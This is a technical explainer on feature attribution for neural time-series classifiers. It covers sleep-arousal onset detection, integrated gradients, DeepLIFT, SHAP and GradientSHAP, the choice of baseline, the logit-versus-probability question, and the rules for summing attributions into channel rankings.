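# Ranking input channels by feature attribution: from one predicted onset to a whole dataset in neural time-series classifiers

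## Onset detectors, input channels and attributions

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's output for one input by assigning a share of that output to each value in the input. When the model is a neural network that monitors many sensors, the shares can explain a single alarm by showing which sensors raised the score and when. An analyst can also sum the shares over time and across many alarms to rank the sensors for a whole dataset. The ranking depends on the model and on the analyst's choices about which output to explain, which values represent an absent signal, how to sum the shares and which alarms to include.

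### From scores to a predicted onset

A multichannel recording is a table of numbers with a row for each channel and a column for each time point. A channel is one input signal over time, such as an EEG lead (a measurement of brain waves from electrodes on the scalp) or the output of a pulse sensor. We write $x[c,t]$ for the value of channel $c$ at time $t$. These tables are large. *ALPEC* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for evaluating detectors of arousals, the brief activations that interrupt sleep. It pads every channel of a night's recording to $2^{23}$ values, about nine hours at 256 values a second, so thirty channels make a table of about 250 million numbers.

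The classifier turns this table into scores between 0 and 1. For some classifiers, the developer cuts the recording into windows of fixed length, often 30 seconds in sleep research, and the network outputs one score per window. Others take the whole recording and output a score $p_i$ for every time point $i$. DeepSleep, the network that Kraft and colleagues adapted, is of this pointwise type. It did not train well on single onset points, so they marked a ten-second interval around each annotated onset as positive. A high score therefore means that an onset is probably nearby, and the score curve around a detected onset tends to be a hump with some width.

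Turning the curve into events takes a few steps. Kraft and colleagues smooth the scores with a three-second average and then apply a threshold $h$:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \ge h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each unbroken run of ones is a candidate event. With a windowed classifier, every time point takes the label of its window. The peak of a candidate is the time point with the highest score, $m = \arg\max_i p_i$, and two neighbouring candidates become one event if their peaks are less than ten seconds apart. The predicted onset is the time of the highest score in the event. Suppose the score stays above the threshold from second 100 to second 104, with a peak of 0.6 at second 102, and again from second 107 to second 111, with a peak of 0.8 at second 109. The peaks are seven seconds apart, so the two candidates become one event from second 100 to second 111, with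 its predicted onset at second 109. If the peaks were twelve seconds apart, there would be two events and two predicted onsets to explain.

The threshold matters as much as the merging. Kraft and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the training recordings and keep the one with the best F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalises missed events more than false alarms. In five training runs with different random seeds, on one class of arousals, this procedure chose thresholds from 0.03 to 0.22, and the detector found between 42% and 82% of the true events. They also count a prediction as correct if it falls within 15 seconds of the annotated interval. A predicted onset is thus a well-defined point on the score curve, but not necessarily the exact second at which the sleeper's brain activity changed.

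### The attribution map and its baseline

An attribution method divides a single number among the input values. For an event with predicted onset $\tau$, the natural choice is the score at that point, $F(x) = p_\tau(x)$. The attribution map $A$ has the same shape as the recording, and each entry $A[c,t]$ is the share of $F(x)$ credited to $x[c,t]$. The entry is positive if $x[c,t]$ raised the score and negative if it lowered it. All the methods below give signed attributions like these, which Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, contrast with unsigned ones that give the strength of an effect without its direction.

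A share is a share of some change, so computing it requires a comparison. An input can't be left out of a neural network, because every cell of the table must hold a number. The baseline $x'$ is the reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for absent information. Many analysts use zeros. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject zeros for heart recordings because no physiological state produces an all-zero trace. They instead use the same kind of recording from a person at rest.

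With a baseline in place, one can state the property that makes it reasonable to speak of shares at all. An attribution map satisfies completeness if its entries add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{t} A[c,t] = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the score at the predicted onset is 0.9 and the baseline scores 0.1, completeness requires the attribution entries to sum to 0.8. This condition is also called "summation-to-delta", "local accuracy" and "efficiency". It constrains only the sum, so a method that credited the full 0.8 to one arbitrary cell would also satisfy it.

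A local explanation, such as the map for one arousal, explains a single prediction. A global explanation, such as a ranking of channels for a dataset, summarises the model's behaviour over many predictions. Both are post-hoc here, meaning that the analyst computes them after training, without changing the model's weights. Post-hoc methods therefore work on existing detectors, but the explanation is a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

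### Five ways to divide an output

The attribution calculations in common use come mostly from a few papers published between 2017 and 2019, and recent work on time series still builds on them. Jang and colleagues modify integrated gradients, and Getnet and colleagues change its baseline. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) use DeepLIFT to explain a sleep-arousal detector.

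The function $f(a,b) = 2a + ab$ shows how the methods differ. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ can be treated as two channels with a single time point each. The output is 5 at $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are zero, so the attributions to $a$ and $b$ must sum to 5 if the method is complete.

#### Ablation

The oldest idea is to replace one input with its baseline value and record how far the output falls:

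$$A_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Setting $a$ to zero takes the output from 5 to 0, so $a$ receives 5. Setting $b$ to zero takes it from 5 to 2, so $b$ receives 3. The attributions sum to 8. The product term $ab$ contributes 3 to the output and becomes zero when either input is set to zero, so ablation counts it in both attributions.

Ablation can also understate an input's importance. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so ablation gives each a score of zero even though together they account for the whole output. Such saturation is a concern in multichannel recordings, where several sensors often register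 the same bodily event.

#### Integrated gradients

The gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly. At a single point it misleads in the saturated case, where it is zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

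$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Getnet and colleagues write out the two-step proof of completeness for recordings with several leads. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum over inputs of each gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives $F(x) - F(x')$, and the integral of each term is one input's attribution.

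In the example, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 + b$, or $2 + 3\alpha$ on the line, which integrates to 3.5. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, or $\alpha$ on the line, which integrates to 0.5. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 3 gives 3.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. These total 5, with the product term split evenly between $a$ and $b$.

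In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral, and the gap between the total attribution and $F(x) - F(x')$ indicates the error. The straight line from $x'$ to $x$ creates a further problem for time series. Jang and colleagues point out that, with a zero baseline, every intermediate point is the same recording at a lower amplitude. The temporal pattern stays intact, so the gradients carry no information about the effect of disrupting it, and such faint recordings may be absent from the training data.

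The 2017 paper derived integrated gradients from axioms, including sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that an input receive a non-zero attribution if it alone differs from the baseline and the output changes. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later authors found counterexamples to early claims that integrated gradients is the only method meeting such requirements. They give four sets of axioms under which it is unique within a class of methods, so an analyst who prefers other axioms need not use it.

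#### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs no integral. The analyst runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input and notes, for every neuron, the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations. The method then works backwards from the output. For a neuron $y$ with input $x$ it defines a multiplier, the contribution of $x$ to the change in $y$ divided by the change in $x$:

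$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta y}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier resembles a gradient over a finite distance, and multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do. Suppose an input reaches the output through a layer of hidden neurons. The multiplier from the input to the output is the sum, over those neurons, of the multiplier from the input to the neuron times the multiplier from the neuron to the output. Multiplying this sum by the input's difference from the baseline gives the input's contribution. The contributions of all the inputs sum to the change in the output, so completeness holds.

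The rule for computing the multiplier depends on the kind of neuron. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function of a single input, the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In the saturated network, this gives each input 0.5, whereas ablation gave zero. A third rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the order in which they enter.

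The product $ab$ in the example is neither a weighted sum nor a function of one input, so DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how the network computes it. If the network computes it from squares, using the identity $ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2\right]$, the Rescale rule gives each input 1.5 from the product, and the totals are again 3.5 and 1.5. Another construction of the same function might give different numbers, which would violate implementation invariance.

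#### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $n$ inputs and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. Input $i$ receives its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the inputs could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

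Two inputs can be added in two orders. If $a$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and adding $b$ then raises it by 3. If $b$ is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding $a$ then raises it by 5. The average contributions are 3.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this formula as SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of effects, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, give absent inputs zero attribution, and never lower an input's attribution if the model changes so that the input contributes more or the same amount. The theorem holds for a given definition of absence. SHAP treats absent inputs as unknown and defines the payoff $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known inputs, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, so the attributions sum to the output minus the average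 output.

That expectation is hard to compute, and the usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from other examples. But sensor channels are seldom independent. For example, breathing belts on the chest and abdomen move together, so pairing one patient's chest signal with another's abdomen signal produces a recording that no sleeper would generate.

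The number of subsets is the other obstacle. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and a recording has millions of entries. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and recovers the Shapley values by a weighted linear regression, in which a subset of size $s$ out of $n$ has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. Another remedy is to use fewer players. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the entries of a time window by sensor or by time point before computing anything, so a whole channel can enter or leave as one player.

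Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on $2a + ab$ but disagree on $\min(a,b)$, which equals 1 at the same point. Along the line from zero to that point, $a$ is the smaller input, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero and integrated gradients credits 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. Shapley values credit 0.5 to each, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to argue for RevealCancel, which also splits the credit evenly, while the Rescale rule gives all of it to the smaller input. A detector that responds only when brain waves and muscle tone change together behaves much like a minimum. Integrated gradients and Rescale would rank the weaker signal first, while Shapley values and RevealCancel would rank the two equally, and both results would satisfy completeness.

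#### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP joins the two lines of work. Its formula comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, who call the method expected gradients. They average integrated gradients over a distribution $D$ of baselines, usually the training data, and estimate the baseline average and the path integral together by random sampling:

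$$A_i = \mathop{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Completeness now means that the attributions sum to $F(x)$ minus the mean output over $D$. Suppose the example has two equally likely baselines, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The attributions are 3.5 and 1.5 from the first baseline, and 0 and 2 from the second, where $a$ equals its baseline value. Averaging them gives 1.75 and 1.75, so adding the second baseline replaces $a$'s clear lead with a tie. These averages sum to 3.5, which is the output of 5 minus the mean baseline output of 1.5.

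Sampling also adds noise to the attributions. The *GradientSHAP* implementation in Captum, a software library for neural networks, draws five samples per input by default. With the zero baseline alone, a single draw of $\alpha$ gives attributions of $2 + 3\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. Averaged over five draws, the sum of the two attributions has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. Captum can also add random noise to the input before each draw, but adds none by default.

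#### Access and cost

Access to the model often determines the choice of method, regardless of these properties. A hospital that can only send recordings to a vendor's detector and receive scores back can use only ablation and Kernel SHAP. The other methods require access to the network itself, and DeepLIFT also requires software that has a rule for every type of neuron in the network.

| Method | Needs from the model | Work for one attribution map | Attributions sum to |
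|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Outputs | One run for each entry or group, plus one for the intact input | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients with respect to the input | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, the range that Erion and colleagues cite from the original paper | Output minus baseline output, up to numerical error |
| DeepLIFT | Activations of all neurons and a rule for each type | One run each on input and baseline, one backward pass | Output minus baseline output |
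| Shapley values | Outputs | $2^n$ subsets for an exact answer, a sample of them with Kernel SHAP | Output minus the average (or baseline) output |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients with respect to the input | One gradient evaluation per random sample | Output minus mean baseline output, on average over samples |

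## Explaining a single predicted onset

A detector that scores every time point of a night produces millions of values, and its training does not determine a baseline. An analyst explaining one arousal therefore has to choose both a score and a baseline, and each choice can change which channels rank highest.

### Which score to explain

Kraft and colleagues explain only the score at the predicted onset, which keeps the computation small and the display simple. An analyst could instead explain the average score over the event. For all five methods described above, this produces the average of the maps for the individual time points, provided the baseline stays the same. The averaged map therefore mixes the explanation of the peak with explanations of the flanks, where the score is barely above the threshold. It depends less on which time point scores highest, but it does depend on the threshold,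 which determines where the event begins and ends.

Output smoothing adds a similar complication. At 256 values a second, a three-second average combines 768 raw scores, so a map for the smoothed score averages 768 maps. If the analyst instead explains the raw score at the smoothed curve's peak, that score may be lower than its neighbours, because the raw curve need not peak there.

These options all concern why the score is high, but a clinician may want to know why it rose at that moment. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A predicted risk of 50% is good news if it has fallen from 90% and alarming if it has risen from 10%.

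Suppose a sleep detector gives the baseline input a score of 0.1, and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the ten seconds before an onset. Breathing contributes 0.4 to the score at both the start of this period and the onset, while the contribution from brain waves rises from 0 to 0.3. Breathing ranks first in an explanation of the score at the onset, but brain waves account for the entire rise.

This subtraction of one map from another is valid for methods that are linear in the output and satisfy completeness, if the baseline is fixed. Kim and colleagues prove that for a classifier with a sliding window, the change in score then splits into three parts:

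- the attributions of values that have just entered the window
- the changes in attribution of values that are in both windows
- minus the attributions of values that have dropped out

A score can rise without new evidence when a measurement that had lowered it leaves the window. A network that takes the whole night as input has no moving window, so its scores at the two time points come from the same input. The difference between the two attribution maps then adds up to the rise in score only if the baseline gets the same score at both time points, which a baseline of random noise does not guarantee.

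For other methods, Kim and colleagues apply the method directly to the difference between the two scores. They tested this with DynaMask, a method that learns which inputs to keep and which to disturb. They removed the 50 highest-ranked values one at a time and added up the changes in the difference. The total was more than 80 times larger when they applied DynaMask directly to the difference than when they subtracted two ordinary DynaMask maps.

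Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, modifies integrated gradients by using the previous window as the baseline. *DeltaSHAP* adapts Shapley values to explain changes between consecutive predictions. An earlier method, FIT, from *What went wrong and when?* (2020), scores each observation by how much it contributes to the change in the model's predicted probabilities at that step.

### Logit or probability

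Most detectors first compute an unbounded number, the logit $z$, and then convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The analyst can attribute either the logit or the probability, but the probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. Suppose the baseline logit is 0, a probability of 0.5. A logit of 2 raises the probability to about 0.88, a gain of 0.38, while a logit of 6 raises it to about 0.998, a gain of 0.50, although the second logit is three times the first. Detectors of rare events often operate near 0, where a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.10 takes the same increase in the logit, about 2.4, as a rise from 0.50 to 0.92.

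Attributing the probability instead of the logit can change the order of channels within one event, depending on the method. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule preserves the order because it multiplies every attribution by the same factor, $\Delta p / \Delta z$. Ablation also preserves it, because a larger fall in the logit always means a larger fall in the probability. Integrated gradients can reverse it. Suppose that only channel $a$ acts in the first half of the path, raising the logit from 0 to 2, and only channel $b$ acts in the second half, raising it from 2 to 6. The logit attributions are 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. The probability attributions are 0.38 for $a$ and 0.12 for $b$, because the probability had already reached 0.88 when $b$ began to act.

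The cause is the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p)$, which multiplies every gradient. The slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) derives the same factor for networks with several classes, and notes that it can help by damping gradients from the part of the path where the output has levelled off.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing the logit because attributions of the probability are hard to compare between inputs. In their example, the logit is the sum of two features. When the first feature is 50 and the second is 0, the first receives a probability attribution of 0.5. When both are 100, each receives 0.25, although the first now contributes twice as much to the logit as before.

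*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using the probability because training compares probabilities with the labels, and the logits are only an intermediate step. Another argument applies to classifiers that use softmax to convert one logit per class into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), altering a network in this way badly distorts its logit-based maps without changing its predictions.

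A detector with a single sigmoid output does not have this weakness, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. With two class logits, the analyst can explain the difference between them, which stays the same when both rise by the same amount.

Tests have not settled whether it is better to attribute the logit or the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models with a planted trigger, so that the correct attribution is known. Integration-based methods did better on logits than on probabilities, while neither output was consistently better for gradient-based methods. The differences narrowed as the number of classes grew, so the choice may matter more for a detector with only two classes, onset and everything else.

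### Where attributions fall in time

An output can depend only on the values in its receptive field, the stretch of input that the network's connections link to it, so values outside it receive zero attribution. The display usually covers a different stretch. Kraft and colleagues show 60 seconds centred on the predicted onset, less than 0.2% of the padded recording, but they rank channels by attributions from all time points. A channel can therefore rank high because of attributions the user does not see.

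Half of that display covers the time after the onset. A causal model computes each score from current and earlier values only, so its attributions after the onset must be zero. A network that processes the whole night at once, like Kraft and colleagues' detector, can also use later values. Large attributions after the onset then correctly reflect how the model works, but they cannot be early warning signs.

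Attributions often cluster around the onset. One reason is that an arousal is brief, and the detector learned from labels that mark ten seconds around its start. But the architecture of a convolutional network, which computes each value from a few neighbouring values in the layer below, would produce some clustering anyway. With two layers that each combine three neighbouring values, the central input reaches the output by three paths, its neighbours by two, and the outermost inputs by one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that with more layers the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of width $k$ with equal weights, its standard deviation is

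$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of width three have a receptive field of 41 time points, but the influence of those points on the output has a standard deviation of only about 3.7 time points. Roughly 95% of the influence therefore comes from the central 15 points.

The proof covers simplified networks, and Luo and colleagues found that the influential region grows during training. Downsampling also widens the region, while skip connections, which pass signals around intermediate layers, narrow it. Kraft and colleagues' detector is a U-Net, which has both. To check how much of the clustering comes from the architecture, an analyst can compute the same maps for an untrained copy of the network.

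Recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, tend to favour the end of the input. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) used series with all the informative values in the first few steps and random noise afterwards. The gradient map of an LSTM, a common recurrent network, showed importance only in the last few steps. The gradient for an early value is a product with one factor per later step. If each factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient remains after 50 steps.

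*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) removed this bias by modifying the training procedure, but that does not help explain an existing model. Attributions that cluster at late time steps are also not always an artefact of gradients. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) used explanations trained to approximate Shapley values and also found that recent steps dominate predictions of human activity.

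### What stands for a missing signal

Kraft and colleagues point out that a missing feature is harder to define in a time series than in an image, where a black pixel can represent missing information. Much of the information in a time series lies in how the values follow one another, and any replacement values form a new signal that the network will process like any other. For example, a flat airflow trace could come from a detached sensor or from a pause in breathing, which is a common cause of arousals.

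The zero baseline works badly here because every method above gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline. If breathing stops and the airflow signal falls to zero, the airflow channel gets no credit for that stretch, even if the flat line triggered the detection. The meaning of zero also depends on preprocessing. In a blood-oxygen channel scaled from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest reading of the night, not a neutral value. Zeros are still the default in some software, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025).

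Random noise avoids the flat line. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of an EEG but destroys its temporal patterns. Kraft and colleagues also use Gaussian noise, but warn that it may cause artefacts in some channels. For example, noise resembles the signal of a tense muscle, so in a muscle channel it may represent activity instead of its absence. The attributions also change with each random draw unless the analyst averages over many draws.

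The average training example can also serve as the baseline. If oscillations start at different points in different examples, peaks cancel troughs and the average is nearly flat, much like a zero baseline. In an unbalanced dataset, the average also mostly represents the common class. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), a paper on selecting channels, computes a prototype for each class from its training examples and averages the prototypes. Suppose a channel reads 1 in arousals and 0 otherwise, and 5% of the examples are arousals. The ordinary average is 0.05, while the prototype average is 0.5, halfway between the classes. With the prototype average, an arousal differs from the baseline by 0.5 instead of 0.95, so the channel's attribution shrinks.

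Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, show how the choice of baseline affects real attribution maps. Their network uses 37 pressure sensors to detect cracks in a beam that supports a wing section. They ran integrated gradients with three baselines: zeros, each channel with its mean subtracted, and each channel held constant at its mean. Because the method multiplies by $x - x'$, the attributions reflect the whole signal with the first baseline, the channel's average level with the second and its fluctuations with the third.

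The first two baselines gave similar maps, dominated by a few sensors at the front edge of the wing. The constant baseline spread the attributions over more sensors and scattered them across single time points. In one sample, the top three sensors were 14, 15 and 16 with the zero baseline, and 13, 16 and 17 with the constant baseline. The summed attributions per channel were also smaller with the constant baseline, mostly between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of about −2 to 2.

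Franz and colleagues then fed the baselines to the network. Given only the channel means, it chose the right class out of six in 50% of cases at one wing angle and 62% at another. With the other two baselines it did no better than chance. This constant baseline of channel means already contained much of the evidence, so there was less left to attribute. The network's output is a probability, so the attributions summed over all channels cannot exceed 1. A single channel's sum can be near 2 only because the sums for other channels are negative.

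Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work, but the analyst still has to choose the set. For SHAP, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For an arousal, the answer might be quiet sleep in the same patient, so the baseline could come from an undisturbed part of the same night.

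### A critical-care study of predictions at every step

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 attribution methods to a model's repeated predictions for two intensive care patients. Every five minutes, the model estimates whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. It reads 231 features, such as vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, over seven days, or 2,016 time steps. The model is causal, so no prediction can draw on later data.

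Most of these methods produce a separate map for each prediction. Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two consecutive steps during circulatory failure in each of two patients (steps 199 and 200 in one, 1,099 and 1,100 in the other). The maps differed considerably, although the two researchers expected a patient's condition to change little within five minutes. The gradient and SHAP methods assigned the most importance to the current step and almost none to earlier ones, so they revealed little about the build-up to the failure. Yadav and Subbian also saw no clear way to combine the maps, by averaging them, merging them over a rolling window or otherwise.

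The first two findings may be connected. If each map peaks at the step of its own prediction, the peak moves by one column from one map to the next. Two such maps look different when compared by clock time, even if they are identical relative to the moment of prediction. Yadav and Subbian compared the heatmaps only by eye, so they cannot separate this shift from real instability. A model can also react abruptly to small changes in a stable patient, and a faithful map would then change abruptly too.

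They also object that occlusion, ablation and permutation methods often attribute the score at one time step to later observations, which violates clinical causality. In a causal model, changing a later value cannot change an earlier score, so a correct map of that score is zero at all later steps. A nonzero value there suggests an error in the calculation, such as explaining the sum of several scores instead of one. The objection does not apply to a sleep detector that reads the whole night, because later observations do affect its score.

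As a remedy, Yadav and Subbian propose methods that learn a mask over the input. DynaMask looks for a small set of values that is enough to preserve the prediction, and penalises masks that change abruptly over time. It disturbs the remaining values with fixed operations such as blurring or a moving average, whereas ExtremalMask learns the replacement values together with the mask. For both patients, these methods gave smoother maps, with importance rising as the failure approached. FIT gave abrupt maps, as expected from a method that measures shifts in the prediction.

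Smoothness is weak evidence that the masks describe the model better, because DynaMask's training rewards it. Tests on other clinical tasks give mixed results. In Kim and colleagues' removal test on changes in predicted risk, ExtremalMask scored 16.7, integrated gradients 13.4 and DynaMask 11.7, where higher is better. In a similar test on predicted mortality, Jang and colleagues found that integrated gradients scored much higher than ExtremalMask, 0.34 against 0.20. Importances from learned masks are also unsigned and do not satisfy completeness, so summing a channel's row does not give that channel's share of the score.

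## Summing over time points to score a channel

An attribution map has a row of numbers for each channel, and ranking the channels requires reducing each row to a single number, the channel score. When the map satisfies completeness, the sum of a row is the channel's share of the change in output. But most rows contain both positive and negative numbers, and the common ways of combining them can rank the same channels in opposite orders.

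### Seven rules for combining a row

| Rule | Score of channel $c$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_t A[c,t]$ | Net effect on the output |
| Absolute sum | $\sum_t \lvert A[c,t]\rvert$ | Total size of the effects in both directions |
| Positive-only sum | $\sum_t \max(A[c,t],\,0)$ | Evidence for the event, ignoring evidence against it |
| Thresholded sum | $\sum_{t:\,A[c,t]>\theta} A[c,t]$ | Evidence from time points that each contribute more than $\theta$ |
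| Squared sum | $\sum_t A[c,t]^2$ | Size of the effects, with extra weight on large ones |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t A[c,t]$ | Net effect per time point |
| Maximum | $\max_t A[c,t]$ | Largest single contribution |

Only the signed sum preserves completeness, because its channel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The means add up to that difference divided by $T$, the number of time points, so multiplying each mean by $T$ recovers the channel's share. The other rules have no fixed total, so a channel with 40% of the absolute attribution in a map does not account for 40% of the model's score.

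Within one map, the signed sum and the mean give the same ranking because all rows have the same length. Franz and colleagues use the signed sum for their 37 pressure sensors, and *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* uses the mean.

The rules disagree even on a tiny map. Suppose a sleep detector reads three channels at four time points, with these attributions in hundredths of a probability:

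| | EEG | Breathing | Pulse | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (6, −5, 6, −5) | |
| Signed sum | 5 | 8 | 2 | breathing, EEG, pulse |
| Absolute sum | 5 | 8 | 22 | pulse, breathing, EEG |
| Positive-only sum | 5 | 8 | 12 | pulse, breathing, EEG |
| Sum of values above 3 | 5 | 0 | 12 | pulse, EEG, breathing |
| Squared sum | 25 | 16 | 122 | pulse, EEG, breathing |
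| Mean | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 | breathing, EEG, pulse |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | 6 | pulse, EEG, breathing |

The signed sums total 15, so the score at the predicted onset is 0.15 above the baseline score. Pulse contributes only 2 of the 15, because its positive entries sum to 12 and its negative entries to −10. Its absolute sum, which adds the sizes of the entries, is 22. The positive-only sum, here 12, is always halfway between the signed and absolute sums.

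The signed sum shows a clinician why the score is 0.15 above baseline, but the detector uses the pulse more than that channel's signed sum suggests. If the model adds up the effects of its inputs, replacing the whole pulse channel with its baseline lowers the score by 0.02, but replacing only the second and fourth values raises it by 0.10. An absolute sum is better at finding channels like this, where a short disturbance could change the prediction.

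Attributions often alternate in sign when the signal oscillates. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the signal and the baseline, which changes sign every half-cycle if the baseline is the signal's average. If the network responds to the channel's average level, the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, so the attributions alternate and cancel when summed. This is correct, because the oscillation has no net effect on the average. If the network instead responds to the waveform itself, the gradient can change sign with the signal, which makes the attributions mostly positive. Summing absolute values does not distinguish these cases, because it discards the signs.

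A positive-only sum is suitable for showing the evidence for an alarm, but it leaves out the evidence against it. A channel with attributions of 6 and −9 would score 6 even though it lowered the output overall. Adding a threshold also removes small positive values, but the threshold is another setting to choose. In the example, breathing scores 8 with any threshold from 0 to just below 2, and 0 with a threshold of 2 or more. Kraft and colleagues combine a positive-only rule with a threshold in their sleep-arousal study.

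Some tests of attribution maps also differ in how they handle signs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* uses two tests that disturb the most important values first. One orders values by absolute attribution, while the other ignores values with zero or negative attributions. The two tests can therefore give different results for a map with large negative entries, such as the pulse row above.

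Squaring has a longer history with gradients than with attributions. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) score each input by its root-mean-square gradient over the training data, squaring so that positive and negative values do not cancel. For recurrent networks with an output at every step, they take the gradient of each output with respect to the channel's value at the same step, then average over the steps. They measure the influence of earlier values with a separate score for each time lag.

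On a network that predicts credit card defaults, the method took half a second for 25,000 examples, while LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, took six hours. But scores based on gradients alone do not satisfy completeness.

### Sampling rate, length, padding and scale

Most networks need all channels at the same sampling rate, so preprocessing often repeats a slow sensor's readings. Suppose the breathing row in the example came from a single measurement repeated four times. If the network had taken that measurement as one input, integrated gradients would have given it an attribution of 8, because by the chain rule the effects of the copies add up. The signed sum is 8 either way. With the single input, the maximum would rise from 2 to 8, moving breathing from last place to first, and the squared sum would rise from 16 to 64, moving it from last place to second.

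Lowering the time resolution of the map has a similar effect on absolute sums. If the analyst adds neighbouring pairs of attributions, the pulse row becomes (1, 1). Its absolute sum falls from 22 to 2, and pulse drops from first place to last, while the sums for EEG and breathing do not change. An absolute sum can therefore depend on the time resolution at which it is taken. An analyst can choose that resolution deliberately, for example by summing the signed attributions within each heartbeat or breath and then adding the absolute values of those sums.

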